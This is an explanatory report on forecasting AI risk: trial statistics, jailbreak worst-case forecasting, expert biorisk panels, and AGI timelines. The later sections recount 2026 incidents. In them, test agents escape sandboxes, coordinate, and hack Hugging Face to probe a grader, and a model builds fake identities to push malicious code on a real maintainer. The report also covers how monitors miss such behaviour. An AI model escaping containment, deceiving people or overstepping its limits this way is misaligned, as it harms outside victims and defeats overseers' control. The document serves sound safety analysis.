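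These experiments used two-layer models and ran on a single consumer graphics card. The simpler circuit also came first in public models of up to about a billion parameters, but their developers had published only one training run for each setup, so Howe could not use them to test forecasts of how the timing varies from run to run. Howe states that the work does not establish a method for frontier models. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows which internal component develops beforehand, and a developer that trains a frontier model once has no set of blocked runs on which to measure false alarms. Finding such components would take a much better understanding of how models work. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this understanding lags behind models' abilities and may fall further behind.

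### What clean trials can rule out

Rare behaviour raises a different forecasting problem, because the model already exists and only the number of uses changes. Suppose that testers run *n* independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

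After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the trials can't show that. To rule out more than one expected failure in 100 million uses, testers would need 300 million clean trials.

The same calculation applies to results that look reassuring. GPT-6 Astra entered no false data in Apollo's 20,000 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of 0.015%. Howe's final rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

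The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Thousands of runs in a constructed scenario without a failure would bound the failure rate for that scenario only.

### Predicting the worst request

Testers can learn about rare failures without running more trials, because some trials without a failure come closer to one than others. A request for instructions to make a poison might get a refusal nearly every time but a useful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the request's *elicitation probability*. Their method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of requests to predict the highest in a much larger one.

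For each request with elicitation probability *p*, they calculate a score

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises with *p*. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line. To estimate the worst of 100,000 requests, they find the score that only one request in 100,000 should exceed, and convert it back into a probability.

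On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln *p* for the worst one by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

| Number of requests | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

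A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 requests would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. By the time 100,000 requests have been sent, someone will probably have found a wording that works about once in 60 tries, and could repeat it until it succeeds.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each, another model wrote 100,000 requests, so the researchers could compare their forecasts with the true worst case. The models tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's most capable. When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close.

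Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high. These were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest.

Most of these forecasts predicted the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. A serious drawback is that so much sampling takes a lot of compute. Calculating the probabilities directly takes less, but outside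 testers would need grey-box access to do it.

A large deployment can be risky even if each request carries little risk. If 100,000 people each send a different request with a 1 in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance that at least one person gets a harmful answer is about 86%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

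They used the same method to forecast whether a model would seek power, avoid shutdown or try to copy itself elsewhere. They sampled system prompts, which are the standing instructions a business gives a model, and had the model choose between two actions in a described situation. On questions where no sampled prompt made the harmful choice more likely than not, the forecast of that choice's highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average. But a model's choice between two described actions may be a poor guide to what it does as an agent with real tools.

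The accuracy figures all depend on the test requests and the later requests coming from the same source. Jones and colleagues drew both from one pool and varied only the number. Real attackers change their approach when a request fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model, so the worst real request may be one that no sample of this kind contains. Jones and colleagues also extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, while a developer that tests 1,000 requests and then serves a billion would be extending it by six.

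A developer can make the sample more realistic by drawing it from past use or a small trial release. Jones and colleagues suggest recalculating the forecast as requests come in after release, which would show whether the worst cases are growing faster than predicted. This would help with gradual changes in how people use a model but give little warning of a new attack that works on the first attempt.

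## Forecasts by experts

Researchers have no series of scores to extrapolate, and no sample for small-sample methods, when they ask how much more likely an epidemic becomes once a chatbot can troubleshoot virology experiments. For questions like this, they use *expert elicitation*, in which they ask well-chosen people for probabilities and combine the answers.

### Questions, panels and scores

People can check a forecast only if it is clear in advance what would count as the event. Organisers therefore attach a *resolution rule*, which fixes the deadline, the evidence and who decides. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many of the surveys on AI, asked about the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan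 Mayland describes reading the resolution rule first. The body that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. He therefore answered 2% for 2027, almost regardless of how good AI was at mathematics, and 40% for 2030. He also looks for a base rate (how often such things have happened) and does a "pre-mortem", imagining that the forecast has failed and working out why.

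Panels usually combine specialists with *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. LEAP, the institute's standing panel on AI, has more than 330 specialists and 60 superforecasters. Organisers usually report the median answer, which a few extreme answers barely affect. If five people answer 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is 2.3%. The choice between median and mean can therefore greatly change the reported risk of a rare disaster.

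The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 70%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Superforecasters had a score of 0.081 on the institute's public leaderboard in October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). A forecaster would get about the same score by giving a 72% probability to every event that happened and 28% to every event that didn't.

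### Predicting test results

Phuong and colleagues also commissioned professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to predict when models would do well on their 2024 tests. The median dates fell between 2025 and 2029, depending on the skill. For hacking, the early end of that range seems more accurate, since by April 2026 a model could complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company. But the forecasters were predicting performance on different tests, so this result doesn't show whether they were right.

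A survey at the end of 2024 gives a cleaner check. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares them with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
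| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record for a year of fast change, though some respondents answered after OpenAI had announced o3, partway through the survey. That model alone raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

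The forecasts were furthest off on the hacking benchmark, the one most relevant to catastrophic risk. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pimpale and colleagues' formula, which does not include companies' motives, also predicted too low a score for Cybench (at most 66%) and too high a score for SWE-Bench Verified (87%).

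The same people estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. Their median forecasts were 60% that cybersecurity would go from low to medium, 65% that model autonomy would do the same, and 30% that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would go from medium to high. All three happened, so the forecasts have an average Brier score of (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49)/3 ≈ 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April.

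Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the reasoning behind the weapons forecast is informative. Many respondents doubted that a model would devise a truly new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. It thinks their mistake was not expecting models to meaningfully help people with basic training, which would also qualify as "high". Companies also assign these ratings using their own judgment, and may be somewhat cautious. Active Site's laboratory trial found that mid-2025 models gave novices no significant benefit.

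Respondents underestimated both hacking scores and the weapons rating, even though half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

### The risk of an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* tries to connect a test result with a harm. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

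The institute then asked the experts to suppose that a test in the first quarter of 2026 showed AI matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions. Under that condition, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. According to the abstract of the study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to reach this level some time after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A second condition, strong answers to long written questions about biological threats, had probably been met as well.

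An expert who thought such a score was at least five years away may have treated its arrival in early 2026 as a sign that AI in general was advancing astonishingly fast. The 1.5% would then reflect everything else that expert imagined in such a world, as well as a model that is good at troubleshooting. The forecast therefore doesn't establish that the annual risk is now 1.5%.

A later survey adds to the doubt. In the second half of 2025, after o3 had met the condition, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question about 2028 to 77 other forecasters and specialists. Their median forecast was still 0.3%, even though the definition now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Either many of them hadn't heard about o3's result, or they thought it mattered much less than the earlier panel had. The middle half of their answers spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to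 1%.

To assess safeguards, the first study used a different scenario, in which AI lets half of all non-experts synthesise live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25%, or 0.4% if closed models had protections against jailbreaks and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

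That is encouraging, but the scenario required frontier models to be closed, and users can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model. The estimate for half of all non-experts making live virus was also slightly lower than the estimate for a high score on a written test, which is odd because the first sounds much more dangerous. It is safer to read both estimates as "several times the baseline" than to rely on the exact figures.

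The 77 respondents also predicted the result of Active Site's trial before they knew it, and here the error went the other way:

| Median forecast of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, although with only 17 virologists, the difference from the other groups could be due to chance. Of the 65 respondents who learned the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

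Expert panels expected models to take years longer than they did to match virologists on written tests. They also expected models to be much more useful in the laboratory than they were, so correcting their forecasts by assuming that everything will come sooner would have made the laboratory forecast less accurate.

### Current timelines

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people now differ by decades. The AI Futures Project, a small research group known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, is near the early end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is near the late end. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers, which the institute collected between 20 April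 and 11 May.

| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that "artificial general intelligence" exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
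| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | As above | Median 2047, on the same condition |

The panel's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A company could automate its own research years before anyone sold such a system. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, while the panel had to allow for that possibility.

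The 2050 date assumes that the event happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. On the panel's figures, the overall chance reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

Definitions explain only part of the gap, however. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that a system will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The panel's experts give roughly a 20% chance by 2039 to a system that only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional, although that system must also meet a cost limit.

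The panel also forecast when a model would complete 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time by METR's measure, a question that leaves little room for differences of definition. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. The best model at the start of the survey could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate. If that task length doubled every 131 days, METR's rate since 2023, it would reach 8 hours in March 2027. At the slower rate for the whole period since 2019, it would reach 8 hours in August 2027. The experts must have expected the trend to slow considerably.

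Early evidence suggests that the experts' forecasts were too low. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 was a time horizon of 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 3.1 hours.

The dates of the two forecasts also matter. The panel answered months before METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, which led Lifland and colleagues to revise their forecast sharply. They infer from the assessment that AI has sped up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. The assessment also surprised the AI Futures Project. Even its most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%. The project takes this as a sign that its model was wrong and offers several possible reasons without settling on one.

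*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows members of the group shifting to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones in 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but a date that can move by more than a year within three months is a poor basis for planning protections that take a year to build.

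Others have also shortened their timelines since the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

Wording can distort even a single survey. The institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed an error in how it presented a forecast. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each description of the pace of AI progress, but the institute presented those shares as the probability of each pace. Someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will call progress "rapid" need not think there is a 30% chance of rapid progress.

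### Probabilities that nobody can score

Forecasting has a solid record on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which events generally happened about as often as forecasters had predicted. But forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased.

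Far fewer questions about catastrophic risks have been resolved. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. These were short-term questions on topics such as AI benchmarks and renewable energy. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall.

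The most important estimates may never be usefully scored. Suppose that one expert puts the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. After a year without one, their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225, both almost perfect. Ten years without an epidemic would be 97% likely if the first expert were right and 86% likely if the second were. Rejecting a constant annual risk of 1.5% at the usual 5% level would take about 200 years without an epidemic, and the technology would be very different by then.

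Researchers can, however, break a catastrophe into steps and check some of them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this for attacks by individuals, combining test results with historical cases and expert estimates. A trial can measure the share of novices who can finish a laboratory task, as Active Site's did. But researchers still have to guess how many people would want to attempt an attack, and the final figure is no more reliable than that guess.

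AI may make forecasting panels much cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A developer could soon get a competent forecast for every new model in minutes. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the things AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do, and most of the questions in the biology study were conditional.

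## Incidents during testing and discoveries after release

Incidents involving AI models can show that something is possible, which no forecast can do, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens. Medical case reports have the same limit. A report on one patient can show that a drug may cause a side effect, but not how often, because nobody has counted the patients who took the drug without trouble. Investigators have documented two incidents from July 2026 in unusual detail, both of which began as tests of hacking ability.

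### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it never intended to release. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents without the safeguards it uses in its products, in an environment that it meant to keep isolated from the internet.

From 8 July, agents got around those controls and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also got into accounts and systems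 belonging to other third parties, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI did not know about the break-in for a week. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious internal activity on 19 July. OpenAI linked this activity to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

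Earlier signs had appeared in May, when agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another and reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline, then resumed its hacking tests two days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

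Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an independent research organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

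OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and their written reasoning shows that they did so mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They expected it to check *how* they had got each answer and wanted to get past that check, but it didn't exist. Some early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had found a way to produce those within hours.

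The 700 agents are closer to a single case than to 700 separate observations, because they read the same messages and copied one another's methods. The proportion that attacked Hugging Face also depends on which agents are counted. It was at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but more than 90% of the 533 that were in contact with one another during the attack.

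OpenAI's response covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, including stricter network controls for research, regular automated security tests, closer monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and a central process for handling incidents. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the agents' prompt. Without it, outsiders can't tell how clearly OpenAI told the agents what was off limits.

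### The UK institute's incident

In late July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because people were careful, rather than because a technical barrier stopped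 the agent.

AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these had not broken out of anything. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but some of the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

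Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate is a poor guide to other settings, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Some agents also found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

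AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most of its testing at the start of October, after making three changes with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Testers now have to justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in these exercises. A purpose-built system monitors each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task. AISI's test design now also includes checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

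These changes make the tests less realistic. Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it, such as Zero Energy, may underestimate what a model could help them do.

### Why the agents did it

AISI's first explanation was that the agents kept looking for ways to finish a hard task. No one had told them to deceive anyone, and AISI had not forbidden it because it thought models with alignment training would not need that instruction. The misconfigured prompts made the behavior worse but did not fully explain it, since some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

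During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues returned to the point just before the agent submitted the malicious code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They edited the software's summary of the agent's earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of bounds.

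After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task, however, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment showed a similar gap between answers and actions. A model's answers about what it considers acceptable can therefore be very weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

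Järviniemi and colleagues call the behaviour "motivated reasoning". In one example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human using such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was in fact real and arguments for a false conclusion tend to be bad. Repeating the experiment with a simulated target would show whether the model also makes invalid arguments that a target is real.

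To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The exercises were like those in which AISI had seen GPT-6 Astra attempt supply-chain attacks.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
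| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a zero in the table, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see how to carry out the attack, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might go through with it. Opus 5.5 stopped because the attack was out of bounds, which is more reassuring. However, the newer Anthropic models also noticed that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned that possibility in only 2% of runs, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Astra's figure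 is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

These results complicate the finding of Anthropic's release audit that Mythos 5 was about as well behaved as Opus 4.8. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 frequently ran out of room to continue and might have tried more often in longer tests. Both findings could be accurate, because an audit that averages over many situations can miss one kind of task on which the model behaves badly.

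The researchers suspect the underlying cause is training that rewards finishing tasks too strongly. Their evidence is indirect, because AISI doesn't know how the companies trained the models.

### When the danger begins

Many decisions about testing still depend on the release date. A check just before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The prototype that did most of the damage was never going to be released, so such a check might not have covered it, and the first warning signs appeared in training two months earlier.

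Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research drew this conclusion in July, writing that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", since a capable misaligned model will already do damage during training or internal testing (quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). METR had organised an assessment around much the same idea before either incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined the agents that AI companies were using internally, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of before each release. By October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) was also describing risks as emerging earlier, during development.

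The argument is convincing for harm that a model does on its own initiative, but less so for misuse. A novice who wants help with a pathogen can't get it from a model that only the developer's staff can use, unless somebody steals the model, so the release date still matters a great deal for this threat. Testing earlier is not enough either. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, and an earlier test in an equally leaky environment would only have created the danger sooner. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

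### Were the tests too permissive?

One could object that the testers created these conditions themselves. Both OpenAI and AISI had removed safeguards that customers would encounter, and AISI had given internet access to agents built to hack. OpenAI says the guardrails on its products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. AISI says that the public can't buy the models in the configurations it tested, and that it knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

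This is a good reason not to conclude that ordinary customers' agents are attacking strangers. The settings also had a purpose, and Hobbhahn defended AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice" in an interview with Scientific American.

But the permissive settings don't fully explain the agents' behaviour. Removing a filter allows a model to invent false identities and pressure a stranger, but doesn't give it a reason to. Some of the simulated runs also included a plain instruction not to attack. Capability tests routinely run without filters during the development of frontier models, so the risk will recur with each new model.

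The settings are even less of an excuse for the lack of supervision, because testers who have to stop a filter from blocking the model can still watch what it does. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the absence of monitoring the failure common to the year's incidents. His description doesn't quite fit OpenAI's case, where tools raised an alert on 27 June and people saw part of the problem but let the test continue.

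Monitoring may not be enough either. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident involving Mythos 5, in which Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made the actions sound legitimate. AISI (2026) therefore concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Evidence from everyday use

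Evidence from everyday work avoids the objection that test conditions are artificial. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

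METR concluded that in February and March 2026 AI agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The Hugging Face incident fits this assessment fairly well. Hundreds of agents pursued a project of their own for days without their developer's knowledge, but they did so inside runs that OpenAI had started, and much of the activity ended when those runs did.

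METR drew partly on past incidents to assess motive. METR (2026) charts each incident by overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and by deceptiveness, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection or hide evidence. The chart helps readers distinguish an agent that openly used a forbidden shortcut from one that lied about it. It can't show how common either behavior is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed.

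METR openly describes how much it depended on the companies. Any of them could have left the project without the public being told. They could also redact confidential information, and METR mentioned the redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. However, no company had the right to approve the final report, although companies did have that right for some of METR's earlier work.

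Government testers also rely on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. An evaluator who embarrasses a company may find it harder to get access next time, so published incidents probably give a milder picture than the full record would.

### What a search can miss

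Even developers find it hard to count incidents, as Anthropic's search of its own records shows. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

The scan had missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR's outside investigation. They contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By the time Anthropic found it, customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months.

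Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million the software flagged. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

Calculating how often Claude breaks into real systems when it has the chance would require the number of runs in which an agent had a hard task, an open connection and no effective supervision. None of the companies has published that number. The available figures are three cases in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, and four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. Neither measures that rate, and most of the 481 million transcripts came from work in which the model had no chance to break into a real system.

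Searchers can also find only the kinds of incident they know to look for. Anthropic looked for signs of internet access, which would help it find break-ins but not, for example, an agent that quietly falsified its results. Incidents with an outside victim are more likely to be discovered because the victim may report them, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

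Misuse by people is even harder to count. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention press reports of terrorists trying to weaponise language models. Such reports show that people try, but they seldom show how much the model helped, if at all. Developers mainly see the misuse their own monitoring catches, and with open-weight models they may see none. Reported cases may therefore rise because misuse has increased, detection has improved or developers have become more willing to publish.

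## What a test result can and cannot prove

A model's success on a test is easier to interpret than its failure. If an agent takes over a simulated network, then it can take over that network with the tools, budget and starting access it had, however skilled the testers were. The testers only have to rule out false alarms such as memorised answers. A failure is evidence that the model lacks an ability only to the extent that the test would have detected that ability. Similarly, a search of incident records that finds nothing is reassuring only to the extent that it was thorough.

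### What a clean result is worth

Testers can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much a clean result should lower their estimate that a model has a dangerous capability. Suppose they think the chance is 20%, and their test misses the capability 30% of the time when it is present but never gives a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 200 have the capability and 800 don't. The test gives a clean result for all 800 and for 60 of the 200, so 60 of the 860 models with clean results have the capability, or 7%. If the test misses the capability 80% of the time, 160 of the 960 models with clean results have it, or 17%, which is only slightly below the testers' initial estimate of 20%.

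In symbols, with a prior probability *p* and a miss rate *m*,

P(present | clean result) = *pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

| Chance before the test | After a clean result, 30% missed | After a clean result, 80% missed | After a clean result, all missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| 20% | 7% | 17% | 20% |
| 60% | 31% | 55% | 60% |

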